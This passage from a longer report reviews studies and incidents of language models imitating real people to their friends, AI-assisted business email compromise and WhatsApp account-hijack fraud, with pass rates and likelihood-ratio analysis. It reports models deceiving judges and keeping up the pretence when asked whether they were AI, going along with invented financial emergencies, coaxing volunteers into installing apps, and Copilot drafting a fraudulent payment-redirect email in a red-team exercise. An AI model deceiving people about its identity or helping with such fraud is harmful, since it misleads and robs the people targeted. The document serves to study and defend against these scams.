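The 54% comes from volunteers who had signed up for such emails, whereas the Braunschweig staff had instructions not to click, so their 10% partly measures how well people follow instructions. For similar emails, the rate in an ordinary inbox probably lies between the two.

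The 43% is a share of survey answers, not a click rate. Ticking a box in a survey has no consequences, and someone who already knows that the message is fake may be answering a different question, such as whether it would have fooled them on a busy day. The figure is useful only when compared with the 31.9% from the same people in the same survey.

It is safer to compare each study's gain over its own generic email, but those emails differed just as much. The 54% rate was more than four times the rate for outdated spam. In Braunschweig, the tailored rate was about 1.8 times the rate for plausible messages about the university's own services. In the survey, it was about 1.3 times the rate for an email that already named the participant's employer. The gain shrinks as the control email improves, as one would expect if much of what people call personalisation is just a plausible reason to write.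 An attacker who already writes sensible generic emails would gain less from tailoring than the 54% rate implies.

The later trials also used older or smaller models than the best available when their results came out. None gave a model access to anyone's private messages, where most shared history is recorded.

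## Language models imitating a person to those who know them, 2025 to 2026

From 2024 on, several research groups used private messages from volunteers to build imitations of those volunteers, then tested the imitations on the volunteers' friends. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of conversations in which the judge believes the other party is the real person.

### Twelve people and 114 acquaintances

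The largest test was *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), conducted at Princeton. *IMPersona* used language models to imitate 12 people and recruited 114 of their acquaintances as judges. Each judge knew whose name was on the chat and spent three minutes messaging either that person or a model posing as them. The judge then rated the other party from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely human"), gave a reason, and learned the answer before the next chat. The researchers timed the models' replies to match the imitated person's typing speed, so that judges could not identify a model by its speed alone.

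Each chat started from one of 120 topics. Some, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, needed almost no personal knowledge, so the judge had to rely mainly on writing style. Others, such as a favourite holiday, called for facts about the person's life. The division is rough, since a judge could bring up a shared memory in a chat about pizza.

The judges knew the purpose of the experiment. Most were computer science students in their early twenties who had used AI before, which probably made them harder to fool than the average friend or parent.

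### Manner from examples, facts from summaries

Shi and colleagues turned each person's message history into examples for fine-tuning. Each example pairs a conversation up to some point with the reply the person actually sent, and training on it makes the model slightly more likely to produce that reply. After thousands of examples, the model's predictions have moved towards the person's usual message length, spelling and abbreviations, and their way of splitting a thought across several messages.

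The fine-tuned model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and the computing cost less than $5. For comparison, the researchers gave three larger commercial models (GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) a sample chat of 15 to 38 messages to imitate, without any further training. These models still sounded much like chatbots. In one conversation Claude used the right slang and abbreviations, but the judge still guessed that it was a machine because the real friend would never have been so enthusiastic.

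Fine-tuning is a poor way to supply facts. In another chat, a fine-tuned model with no other source of information described an expensive camera it had supposedly bought and later sold. The judge replied that they'd had no idea. They noted afterwards that they didn't remember the friend being into photography, but still rated the conversation 6 out of 7 for humanness.

The researchers gave the models a three-layer memory to supply facts. A program summarised each old conversation, combined related summaries, and then wrote general descriptions of longer periods of the person's life, such as several years of quiz competitions. During a chat, another model picked the relevant general descriptions and followed them down to the details. The researchers found that this worked better than an ordinary search, which often returned old or disconnected fragments.

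The models sometimes forced shared memories into conversations where they didn't belong, and smaller models did so more often. Clark's work on common ground suggests why this sounds wrong. Friends leave out what they both know unless the conversation needs it, and then refer to it in a word or two. Someone who recites the details of a trip to a person who was on it sounds like a stranger working from notes. So a correct fact can make a message less convincing if it comes up at the wrong moment or in too much detail.

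The table gives the pass rates and the judges' average ratings on each kind of topic. The last column is the real people's pass rate divided by the imitator's, which is the likelihood ratio of a chat that convinced the judge.

| Who was writing | Pass rate | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5.4% | 2.33 | 1.82 | 13 |
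| o1, prompted, with memory | 12.5% | 1.77 | 2.41 | 5.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.0% | 2.79 | 3.06 | 2.8 |
| Llama, 500 examples, with memory | 25.4% | 3.08 | 2.53 | 2.8 |
| Llama, 4,000 examples, with memory | 35.1% | 2.81 | 4.11 | 2.0 |
| Llama, all examples, no memory | 42.1% | 3.48 | 3.50 | 1.7 |
| Llama, all examples, simple search | 40.8% | 2.97 | 3.94 | 1.7 |
| Llama, all examples, with memory | 44.4% | 3.19 | 4.17 | 1.6 |
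| The real person | 70.5% | 4.39 | 5.05 | |

The amount of training data made the clearest difference. With 500 examples, the small model did about as well as Claude, and with all of a person's messages (13,000 examples on average) it did much better.

The benefit of the layered memory is less certain. It raised the pass rate by about two points over no memory, but with roughly 100 chats per version, each rate could easily be off by five points. It may also have improved answers on personal topics and made those on general topics slightly worse, though these differences in ratings are also small enough to be chance. Judges could be forgiving about facts. One model claimed to have skipped an insane number of classes and then, a moment later, to have skipped none, but the judge gave it the top rating and called it authentic.

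### What a chat that feels right is worth

The best imitation passed in 48 of 108 chats, and the real people passed in 201 of 285. A chat that feels right is therefore

0.705 / 0.444 ≈ 1.6

times as common with the real person as with the imitation. Allowing for the number of chats, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.0, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same judges and the same 12 people appear many times.

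Judges rejected the imitation in 55.6% of chats and the real person in 29.5%. At those rates, if a message was as likely to be forged as genuine beforehand, a conversation that feels right lowers the chance of forgery from 50% to 39%, which is still too high to justify sending money. A conversation that feels wrong raises it to 65%, which is too low to justify cutting off a friend.

In 84 of the chats with real people (29.5%), participants judged someone they knew to be a machine. They had reason to be suspicious, since about 72% of all the chats were with models. At that error rate, an imitation nobody could distinguish from the real person would pass about 70% of the time in this experiment, so the best model's 44.4% should be compared with 70% rather than 100%.

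The ratio would be different in ordinary life, where people rarely suspect a friend of being a machine. A standard way to estimate the change comes from signal detection theory, which treats each conversation as producing an impression of a certain strength. Genuine chats give stronger impressions on average than imitations do, and the judge believes anything above a cutoff. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

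d′ = z(0.705) − z(0.444) ≈ 0.54 − (−0.14) = 0.68

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A trusting person has a much lower cutoff than a judge in an experiment. If they believed the real friend 99% of the time and were otherwise just as good at telling the two apart, they would believe the imitation about 95% of the time.

The likelihood ratio of a chat that feels right would then be 0.99/0.95, or 1.04, which is almost no evidence that the sender is genuine. A chat that feels wrong would be five times as common with the imitation (5% against 1%), so an unprompted feeling that something is off would be rare but worth acting on. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because Levine's theory implies that people who aren't thinking about deception don't compare the message with anything.

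Other differences from the laboratory could make real fraud easier or harder. Three minutes is short, and a fraudster could wait for a busy moment. Models are also much better now than Llama 3.1 8B. The imitated volunteers controlled what the models could reveal about them, and a thief would be less discreet. But the chats ended without a request, whereas a fraudster has to make one, and *Engineered Persuasion* found that unusual requests put people off. Shi and colleagues found that every model they tested eventually went along with financial deception, including invented emergencies, but they did not test whether any friend would have paid.

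### What gave the models away

Judges who often texted with the imitated person were better at spotting the imitation, as were judges with more experience of AI. How close they were to the person did not predict success, and even siblings and good friends struggled if they seldom texted the person.

This makes sense if people learn someone's manner of writing separately for each channel. A brother who always phones may share thirty years of history with his sister and still have little idea how she punctuates a text. That history would help him only if he used it to ask her something, and a chat about pizza gives him no particular reason to. Many parents are presumably in the same position with their adult children.

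Judges consistently exposed the models by asking about something that had just happened, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show, or by asking where the person was or what conditions were like there. Asking outright whether the other party was an AI did not work, because the models kept up the pretence. Well-known tricks for confusing chatbots also failed. Questions about the present require no technical knowledge, which makes them an attractive defence.

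But the models in the Princeton test had no access to the web, and web access weakens part of this check. A model that can search will find out in seconds who performed at halftime, so a correct answer about public news now shows only that the other party is online. The model can look up local weather just as easily if the impostor knows or can guess the town. The impostor still can't know what the person sees from the window, or who is sitting next to them, unless the impostor is also reading their current messages. We won't know how much protection remains until somebody repeats the experiment with models that can search.

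Judges who don't ask questions about shared history have to go by how the writing sounds, and people have mistaken ideas about how machines write. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked people to judge short self-descriptions of the sort found on dating, job and accommodation sites. Participants could not tell which ones a model had written. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, and a model can supply all three. The researchers used these beliefs to produce machine text that people found more human than text written by people.

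Those participants were strangers to the writers, so they could only judge whether a human would write like that, while a friend can judge whether a particular person would. The judge who objected to Claude's enthusiasm was using this better standard, and later experiments suggest how much it matters.

### Friends, strangers and rival impostors

An earlier, much smaller test used email. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) described a writing assistant that people could fine-tune on their own sent mail and run on a laptop. To see whether it could also impersonate them, the researchers showed acquaintances of five authors a mixture of emails and asked which ones seemed to come from a bot. Each judge saw five emails of each kind.

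| Email written by | Judged suspicious | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The author | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on most of the author's mail | 7 of 25 | 28% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 75 emails | 8 of 25 | 32% |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 16 of 25 | 64% |

By these figures, the authors' emails seemed credible only about 1.1 times as often as those from either fine-tuned model. But with only 25 emails of each kind, the true share of suspicious emails could be from about 12% to 43% for the authors and 14% to 48% for the best model. The judges also disagreed, as one found all five emails they read from the best model suspicious and two found none suspicious.

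The test was easier for the models than the Princeton one. Nobody could reply to the emails, and the models wrote from short instructions based on real emails by the same author, so they started with the right content and only had to imitate the author's style. Anyone who steals a mailbox also has plenty of true content, so the result is relevant to a single forged email, but it is little evidence of how the models would do in a conversation.

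*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges who knew the person being imitated with judges who did not. One volunteer contributed about ten years of private messages and answered 60 questions, half everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. Five versions of a small model answered the same questions. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years and five strangers who had read a short profile ranked the answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's.

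The friends most often ranked the volunteer's real answer first. The strangers did not, and they clearly preferred one model's answers to the volunteer's own. So when an answer seemed right to a stranger, that was slight evidence that it was forged. An impostor who tests an imitation on people who don't know the victim will greatly overestimate how well it would convince people who do.

The experiment also tested fine-tuning and access to old messages separately. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where brevity and phrasing matter, and access to old messages helped most with opinions. A model with both beat a model with only old messages in 69% of comparisons, and beat a model with only fine-tuning in 61%. More history increased the overlap with the volunteer's real wording up to about eight years, but not beyond that. Old messages may preserve habits and opinions that the person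 has since dropped.

These findings come from one person, and the friends ranked answers that always included the real one, which someone who receives a forged message does not have. Ranking answers is also a weaker test of conversation than the Princeton chats, in which friends could follow up on an odd reply.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge spends up to ten minutes in one chat with two hidden players, a friend and somebody imitating that friend, and then picks the real one. A perfect imitation would be picked half the time.

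The first players were ten groups of three people who knew each other well. The judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), hardly better than tossing a coin. Even when they were wrong, they were fairly sure, with an average confidence of 72 out of 100. Closeness helps both the judge and the impostor. In the group whose members felt closest to each other, every judge guessed wrong, while in two other close groups every judge guessed right.

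One rule probably explains much of this. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the organisers disqualified anyone who asked personal questions, such as what they had given the other person for a birthday. Players therefore couldn't use Penelope's method and had to judge by manner alone, which even good friends do badly.

For the machine version, one of the researchers used 434,085 messages from his own accounts, dating from 2013 to 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, was not fine-tuned but received relevant passages from these messages, along with his personality test, notes on his style and a short autobiography. Twenty friends who had known him for two to thirteen years then played the game without knowing that a machine was involved.

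When the model competed against another friend who was imitating him, the judge took the model for the real man in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the man himself, the judge chose the model in 7 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The first is compatible with a true rate from 40% to 89%, so the experiment can't show that the model was a better impostor than a friend. At the end, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected that a player might be an AI, though being asked may have prompted some of them to say so.

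The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. Many thought the model had his style but overdid it. One complained of "the overuse of emojis", another of the same greeting three times in the same format, and a third said the model used a favourite phrase too early, since he normally used it at the end of a conversation. Others thought the model lacked his character. When one friend called him incompetent, the model didn't object, and the friend said the real man would have pushed back.

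Shared history also helped when it came up unprompted. One judge recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The model, given the same exchange, did not pick up the reference. Its instructions to stay on topic and avoid facts it couldn't verify may explain both its caution and its failure to argue. It is therefore hard to know how much of the weakness came from the model and how much from the instructions, and newer models might do better.

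### A week of messages from a stranger

All these imitations had to reproduce a past that the impostor had not lived through. A patient impostor can instead build a new shared past with the victim, as Arnaud du Tilh did with Bertrande.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) ran a seven-day experiment with 22 volunteers who thought they were taking part in research on how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two strangers, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One stranger was a member of university staff with six hours of training in romance scammers' methods. The other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It summarised each day's conversation for use on the next, added typing errors and delays, and sometimes sent the first message after a long silence.

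On the last day, the model and the human each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% of volunteers (roughly ten people) did so for the model and 18% (roughly four) for the human. Volunteers also rated the model higher for trust, especially emotional trust, and one called it "a very good listener". They sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages.

The difference in trust is more convincing than the difference in compliance. If both partners were equally persuasive, a gap of ten to four would arise by chance between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many volunteers said yes to both. The partners also recommended different apps: the human a puzzle game, and the model a productivity tool. The human partners were colleagues doing this as part of their normal work, and professional scammers might have done better. The result suggests that a model can keep up a friendship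 for a week, and that a tired person's replies may be less attentive than a model's.

By the seventh day, the model and the volunteer had a shared history. If the volunteer had asked what they talked about on Tuesday, the model could have answered correctly from its summary. A correct answer would show that the sender was the same one as on Tuesday, but not who that sender was. An impostor could build up the same kind of evidence after gaining a victim's trust by posing as a friend with a new number, though no experiment here tested both steps together.

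The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds, most of them victims of trafficking, about how the compounds operate. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 on described daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies based on the chat so far. Nobody reported models running whole relationships alone. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper and senior staff handled the final stage, when the scam's target pays.

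### Whether imitations pass authorship tests

Besides asking friends, researchers can check an imitation with authorship verification, a statistical test of whether one person wrote a given text. Forensic linguists have used similar comparisons in murder cases. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife, Debbie, during a trip around the world and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He copied her habit of using semicolons, but the linguists on the case saw that he put them in different grammatical positions than she did.

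Starbuck's careful forgery satisfied its readers for years but failed an expert analysis. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, examined whether a language model would do better. They used emails from Enron employees, a collection of text messages and chats, and tweets by British users. For each collection, they gave GPT-4o samples of a target author's writing and had it rewrite someone else's text in that author's style. Their four prompting methods ranged from a single sentence to a planned procedure with several drafts.

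Six verification methods then compared each imitation with the target's genuine writing. Their scores were logarithms of likelihood ratios, the same measure used for a familiarity cue. A positive score means the text is more probable if the target wrote it, a negative score means it is more probable if somebody else did, and a score near zero is little evidence either way.

Most scores were negative in all three collections, meaning that the tests rejected the imitations, and the elaborate prompts produced no better imitations than the simple one. The tests rejected imitated tweets most firmly and imitated emails least firmly. One method, AdHominem, often scored close to zero, neither accepting nor clearly rejecting the imitations.

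Some methods were better at rejecting the model's imitations than at rejecting genuine texts by the wrong human. On Enron emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for the imitations. Zeng and Nini attribute this at least partly to GPT-4o using a wider range of words than the real authors did in texts of the same length. People are recognisable largely by the phrases they repeat, and the imitations lacked that repetition. Friends in the Personal Imitation Game complained instead of too much repetition, but they were noticing a few conspicuous catchphrases, while the tests measure the whole vocabulary.

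*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, by Gupta and Ishihara (2026), tested newer models on the same question. They picked 100 Amazon reviewers whose reviews were unusually consistent, gave each model three reviews by one person, and asked it to imitate that person in a review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if an authorship measure rated it as close to the reviewer's own texts as one person's reviews usually are to each other.

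| Model | Imitations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Under each of two prompts, its 200 reviews contained around 700 sentences that matched the samples exactly, even though one prompt told it not to copy. The reviewers' own texts had only 58 exact sentence matches with each other. The other models wrote in recognisable styles of their own, and a simple classifier based on word counts identified which model or human had written a review about 87% of the time.

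Copying a person's real messages is a poor way to imitate their writing, but it may work well for deceiving people who know them, as Emotet's stolen conversations showed. A test that measures only style can accept copied text, so Gupta and Ishihara recommend checking for copied passages as well. They also found that consistent writers were easier to imitate, whereas an unusual style made no reliable difference. The same consistency makes a writer easier for friends to recognise.

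More determined attackers may do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite 2025 work by Alperin and colleagues in which imitations by freely available models, made with more strategic methods, fooled verification systems up to 78% of the time. Although this is a maximum, it suggests that the near-zero rates for simple prompts reflect a lack of effort as much as a lack of ability.

The evidence doesn't yet show that statistical tests catch forgeries that friends miss, because the tests and the friends were given different kinds of forgery. Both 2026 authorship studies used prompting alone, and prompted GPT-4o rarely fooled friends either, passing in only 5.4% of the Princeton chats. The imitations that did fool friends came from fine-tuned models, which learn a person's repetitions directly from thousands of messages and so might also lose the excess variety that gave GPT-4o away. An experiment that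 gave the same messages from fine-tuned models to both friends and authorship tests would show whether the tests can detect imitations that fool friends.

The tests also need more text than a fraudster has to send. For the tweets, Zeng and Nini compared about 500 words of disputed writing with 2,000 words of known writing, while a request for money can be as short as ten words. Before running the tests, they removed greetings and sign-offs from the emails, and emojis from the tweets and text messages. Those are some of the cues that readers notice most, so copying a friend's sign-off may do a lot to help an impostor convince the recipient, even though it has no effect on such a test.

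## Attackers inside mailboxes and chat accounts, 2025 to 2026

Volunteers in the imitation experiments provided their own messages, but a criminal has to steal a shared history or make one up. Security companies, police and newspapers described both during 2026. Their accounts are weaker evidence than the experiments, because many come from companies that sell protection and few establish what a language model contributed.

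### Public facts, stolen conversations and invented ones

A forger can build a shared history from public facts, stolen conversations or invented ones, and the recipient's chance of noticing the forgery differs among the three.

Public facts, such as a job title or a conference talk, are the easiest to get. The Braunschweig emails were based on such facts. A recipient who checks them will find that they are true, but this does not confirm who sent the email.

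Stolen conversations contain messages that the two people really exchanged, so checking them against memory makes a forged message that quotes them more convincing, as with Emotet's copied threads. A criminal who also controls the account can continue the conversation where it began.

Inventing something about the recipient's own past is risky, because the recipient was there. A forger can avoid this risk by inventing a conversation between other people. An accounts clerk, for example, has no memory of what the chief executive wrote to a supplier last week, so can't check the forged version against it. Forwarded threads are also routine in offices, where they often serve as the paperwork for a request. But anyone can type one, so an invented thread has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however much it looks like a record.

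### What an archive adds

A stolen archive is useful for more than quotation. It also shows who trusts whom, what is pending and how each person writes.

A mailbox shows things an organisation chart doesn't, such as whose requests people carry out at once, who always asks for paperwork, and which colleague the boss consults before paying anything. In *Engineered Persuasion*, GPT-4o had to guess at these details.

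Pending business matters more, because it lets the forger avoid making an unusual request. If the office already expects to pay an invoice on Friday, the forger only has to ask for the money to go to a different account. An attacker who can read the mailbox also doesn't need lucky timing, which helped some of Bethany and colleagues' emails.

People also write differently to different correspondents. A chief executive who sends the finance team two-word replies may write long, joking emails to an old friend. Unlike public posts, a mailbox contains samples of how its owner writes to each person. Forging a single email takes far less imitation than forging a conversation.

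The attackers Ho and colleagues studied had all of this but rarely used it. Reading a stranger's correspondence, often in a foreign language, is slow for a person, but a model can do it in seconds.

### Barracuda's simulated takeover

Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat*, published in August 2026, describes an attack of this kind from start to finish. Barracuda is the security company whose customers' email Ho and colleagues analysed. Its own testers played the attackers, starting with control of one employee's account. The account included Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, which can read whatever its user can read.

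The testers used the assistant to find out how the company was organised and which conversations were under way. One was between the employee and the chief executive, so the assistant drafted the next message in the employee's style, with a link that looked like an invoice. The chief executive opened the link, which gave the testers access to that account too.

The testers asked the assistant for a refresher on recent financial emails. Within seconds it listed the outstanding invoices and transfers, including a $247,500 transfer awaiting final approval. It then drafted an email to the finance team, in the chief executive's usual tone, that mentioned the transfer and asked for the bank details to be changed. The finance team changed them and sent the money to the testers' account. The testers had also diverted the team's replies, so anyone who wrote back to confirm the change would have reached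 them.

Barracuda describes one successful run but doesn't say how many attempts failed, or whether the people who clicked and paid were employees unaware of the test. The company in the exercise seems to be invented, because the transfer concerned Lackawanna County, the setting of the American sitcom *The Office*, and the attackers' email address contained the name of a business that a character in the show starts. The exercise shows that an ordinary office assistant can do each step, but not how often real employees would be fooled.

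Barracuda also sells products that it says would have caught the attack, but it acknowledges that the attack "is not fundamentally new". The assistant gave the testers no access beyond what the stolen accounts already had. They could have found the same payment in a few minutes by searching the chief executive's mailbox for the word "transfer" themselves. The assistant saves perhaps an afternoon on one rich target. It would be more useful to a criminal with hundreds of mailboxes, or one who doesn't read the victims' language.

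The finance team had reason to believe the email because it came from the real mailbox, passed the technical checks, named a real transaction and sounded right. A single theft gave the attacker all four of these, just as the stolen chat log supplied the details about the lunch and the birthday present. That left the request itself as the only evidence of whether the email was genuine.

How much that is worth depends on how rare the request is. Suppose the chief executive genuinely asks for a change of bank details during a payment r times a year, and intruders make the same request v times a year. The chance that any one such request is forged is

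v / (v + r)

In an invented example, intruders request a change of bank details once in twenty years (v = 0.05) and the real chief executive does so once in five (r = 0.2). The chance that a request is forged is v / (v + r), or 20%, so the expected loss from complying with a request to pay $247,500 is $49,500. If the real chief executive makes such requests every month (r = 12), the chance falls to about 0.4% and the expected loss to about $1,000. The formula doesn't include the message's tone or the name of the transaction. The only remaining clue is that the request is unusual, and an office that changes bank details often loses that clue, even if every change is honest.

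### A criminal service that reads the mail

Criminals can already rent software that does part of what Barracuda's testers did. EvilTokens helps its customers break into Microsoft 365 accounts and use them for fraud. According to Cisco Talos' *ARToken*, which credits research by the security company Sekoia, the service runs language models over the stolen mail. Meta's publicly available Llama models score how much financial business a mailbox contains, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translates the emails. The customer receives three business email compromise scenarios tailored to that mailbox.

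Abnormal AI's *EvilTokens* describes the service's mail program, which uses a Llama model to summarise the victim's correspondence, alerts the customer when chosen keywords appear, and lets the customer send email as the account's owner. Atos' *From Prompt to Phish* reports a separate family of platforms, found during an investigation, that collect intelligence from mailboxes and harvest the owners' contacts.

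These features are the best evidence that criminals are using archives in the way that matters here, because somebody built them to sell to criminals and presumably expected them to pay. The service cost $1,500 plus $500 a month, or $7,500 for the first year. A customer who broke into 50 mailboxes a month would pay $12.50 for each that year, about as much as 22 minutes of labour at the average US wage used earlier. Nobody could read ten thousand emails and devise three frauds in 22 minutes. In Herley's terms, the service makes the work nearly scalable.

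The evidence does not cover the frauds themselves. A list of features shows what customers can do, but some may ignore the suggested scenarios, or find them poor, and send everybody the same invoice. The two messages that Cisco Talos recovered from April 2026 came from an earlier stage, when the attackers were trying to get into accounts. The messages were nearly identical, posed as a supplier with an invoice and were sent about four minutes apart. Cisco Talos, Abnormal AI and Atos also sell security services, although that gives them little reason to invent a specific product feature.

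Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and attributed most of them to "low-effort, generic outreach messages". Its researchers saw early signs of the account-stealing method that services like EvilTokens use, but not yet on a comparable scale.

### A million emails with an invented conversation

Attackers can fake a conversation without access to a victim's mailbox. Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft detected more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and other senior people writing to their own companies' accounts departments. Nearly 88% went to recipients in the United States. Each email asked the department to approve a payment of almost $50,000 to ServiceNow, a large business software company, for an annual subscription.

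A detailed invoice with ServiceNow's branding followed the executive's signature. It was addressed to the recipient's company and named the executive. Two supposedly forwarded emails came next, in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase and the handling of the invoice. Criminals had written both sides of the exchange, and Microsoft found no evidence that they had broken into ServiceNow or any of the companies they impersonated.

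The emails combined public facts with an invented conversation. Executives' names are easy to find, and a clerk who received one of the emails could not have known whether the two people in the thread had ever corresponded. The attackers also used the thread to answer questions a careful clerk might ask, such as who had ordered the software, why the invoice came through the boss and why nobody in accounts had heard of it.

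Microsoft lists several flaws in the fabricated thread. The forwarded emails lacked the date lines and indentation that a real mail program would have added, and the sender's name did not match the address. In the thread, the executive told ServiceNow to send the invoice straight to the recipient with no need for a copy, yet the invoice then came from the executive. Someone reading the whole thread closely could have caught this contradiction, but a clerk with forty invoices to process would probably look at the amount and the approval.

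Microsoft suspects AI was used mainly because of the hidden code that controlled the emails' layout. The code had long explanatory comments, neatly labelled sections and a very uniform structure, all common in code written by models. Microsoft also mentions em dashes and banners made of equals signs. It cautions that these signs don't establish how much of the content a model produced, and Smalley (2026) repeats this caveat in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*.

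The caution is right. Comments in the code are evidence about who wrote the template, which had to be written only once. Microsoft introduces the campaign by saying that AI has helped criminals tailor emails to their recipients, but the tailoring in this campaign did not need a language model. Microsoft found that invoice numbers and the story stayed largely the same from one email to the next while company details changed, and office software has been able to fill names into a standard letter for decades. A model may well have written a more convincing letter than the criminals could have.

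The campaign also illustrates why bulk fraud remains attractive. If one accounts department in the million had paid, the criminals would have collected almost $50,000, about 18 times the revenue of the 350-million-email campaign that Herley described. Microsoft does not report whether anyone paid.

### Requests for money inside real chats

In the WhatsApp frauds of 2026, by contrast, the criminals had the real account and the real conversation, and most of them wrote very little.

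According to Singapore police figures in AsiaOne's *Scammers posing as friends and family hijack WhatsApp accounts to seek loans* (2026), at least 128 people lost a total of at least S$249,000 from September to 21 October, an average of about S$1,945 each. The scammers wrote from the accounts of relatives, friends or colleagues, claiming that they could not make a transfer, had reached a transfer limit or needed help with a payment. Some posed as children asking their parents to pay for an AI course or an exchange programme, which is the only mention of AI in AsiaOne's account of the police warning.

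The following week, on 27 October, an accounts assistant surnamed Chen received a compressed file on WhatsApp from a supplier she knew, according to AsiaOne's *Woman's Whatsapp account hacked, sends friends $1,000 loan requests without her knowledge* (2026). After she opened it, more than ten of her contacts got messages asking to borrow S$1,000 each. Somebody may have taken over the supplier's account too, in which case the fraud reached Chen through a working relationship and then spread to her friends.

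In Spain, the intruders mostly got in through iPhones with out-of-date software. In *Los ciberdelincuentes están utilizando cuentas de WhatsApp en iPhone sin actualizar*, INCIBE, the national cybersecurity institute, reported a wave of queries about this. By September the Guardia Civil, a national police force, had 50 complaints from the province of Huelva alone, according to Público's *Alertan de ciberestafas 'zero-click' capaces de acceder a conversaciones* (2026). The victims there had not clicked a link or given anyone a code.

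*Cybercriminals infiltrate genuine WhatsApp conversations in Malaga via unupdated iPhones* (Díaz Alcalá, 2026) describes an attack on a man named Félix. He was at work at eight in the morning when his partner phoned to ask whether he was all right. Someone using his account had asked her for €1,000, saying that his balance had dropped to zero and that he would repay her the next day. The intruders had opened a second session on his account, and the exchange did not appear on his phone.

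Another woman in Malaga learned of the fraud when puzzled friends and relatives called her about a message that read "Can you help me?" The attacker told those who replied that her phone had broken and that she was in a shop buying another. Anyone could have written the message, which contained no nickname or shared memory and was almost too short to have a style. The request was persuasive because it appeared under her account's name, below years of real messages.

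*WHATSAPP WEB OF DECEPTION* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) gives similar examples from June, in which trusted friends and relatives appeared to send a polite greeting and then ask for a favour. These openings are as generic as bulk phishing. Plain requests from a real account can succeed without any imitation, so a successful chat fraud isn't evidence that a language model was used. *Cuidado* (Rigall, 2026), a fact-check for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, concludes that a message from a known person's account doesn't guarantee that the person wrote it.

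### Who says that the criminals copied a style

Some reports claim that intruders imitated the account's owner. The most specific comes from a TikTok video that Maldita.es' *El timo del ‘zero-click’* (2026) transcribes. The speaker's sister had lost control of her account, and the intruder had asked her boyfriend for €1,000. The message opened with *hola* spelled with extra vowels, as the sister writes it. The speaker thought somebody had read the conversation and typed the message by hand.

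The speaker believed that the intruder wrote only to people who had just written to the sister. Her boyfriend got the request after saying good morning, but the speaker, who had been asleep, got nothing. The video also includes a second-hand story about a woman who was chatting normally with her boyfriend when, a minute later, his account asked her for €700, which she sent. A request in the middle of a live conversation would be very hard to doubt.

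The sister's boyfriend doubted the message despite its correct spelling, because she never asked for money and €1,000 was too much. In the formula used for the finance team, r was close to zero here, so almost any such request would be forged, even if he noticed nothing wrong with the writing.

The Turkish case is weaker evidence of AI imitation than its headlines suggest. Heran Duman, of Kocaeli province, told reporters that a fraudster had used Duman's WhatsApp account to ask friends and acquaintances for 20,000 lira (about $415) each. Sabah's *WhatsApp'ta yeni dolandırıcılık tuzağı! Yapay zekayla yazışmaları taklit edip para istemişler* (2026) states in its headline that the criminals used AI to imitate Duman's correspondence. But the claim in the article comes from Mehmet Zeki Konyar, a software engineering academic at Kocaeli University, who was explaining how such frauds generally work.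 Konyar said that intruders find the people an account's owner messages most and use AI to copy the owner's style. Konyar gave no evidence that this had happened to Duman.

Duman described requests that asked everybody for the same sum and said the sender wouldn't ask if it weren't urgent. Identical requests look more like a standard text than like individual imitation. A week earlier, *Experts urge regular phone updates amid surge in WhatsApp account hijacking* (2026), an article from the Turkish news agency Anadolu in The Express Tribune, had also reported that attackers mimic their victims' chatting styles, but it didn't mention AI or name anyone who had seen this happen.

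Some of Duman's contacts believed the message and sent money, but by luck none of it reached the fraudster. Mavi Kocaeli's *Kocaeli'de WhatsApp tuzağı! Herkesten 20 bin TL istediler* (2026) reports that the money arrived in Duman's own bank account, presumably because the senders used account details they already had instead of details from the chat.

Copied spelling would not prove that a model was at work in any case, because imitation by hand is cheap once the chat is open. Take the Singapore average of S$1,945 per victim as the gain, and suppose that a fraudster's time costs S$30 an hour. Ten minutes spent reading a conversation and copying its habits costs S$5. By the condition p × G > c, that effort pays for itself if it raises the chance of payment by only

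5 / 1,945 ≈ 0.26 percentage points

Unlike Herley's attackers, an intruder in a chat account doesn't have to research targets, because the message history shows who is close enough to lend money. A model would help mainly with volume, for example by sorting hundreds of stolen accounts or keeping up several conversations at once. A recipient who sees one suspicious message can't tell whether a model was used this way.

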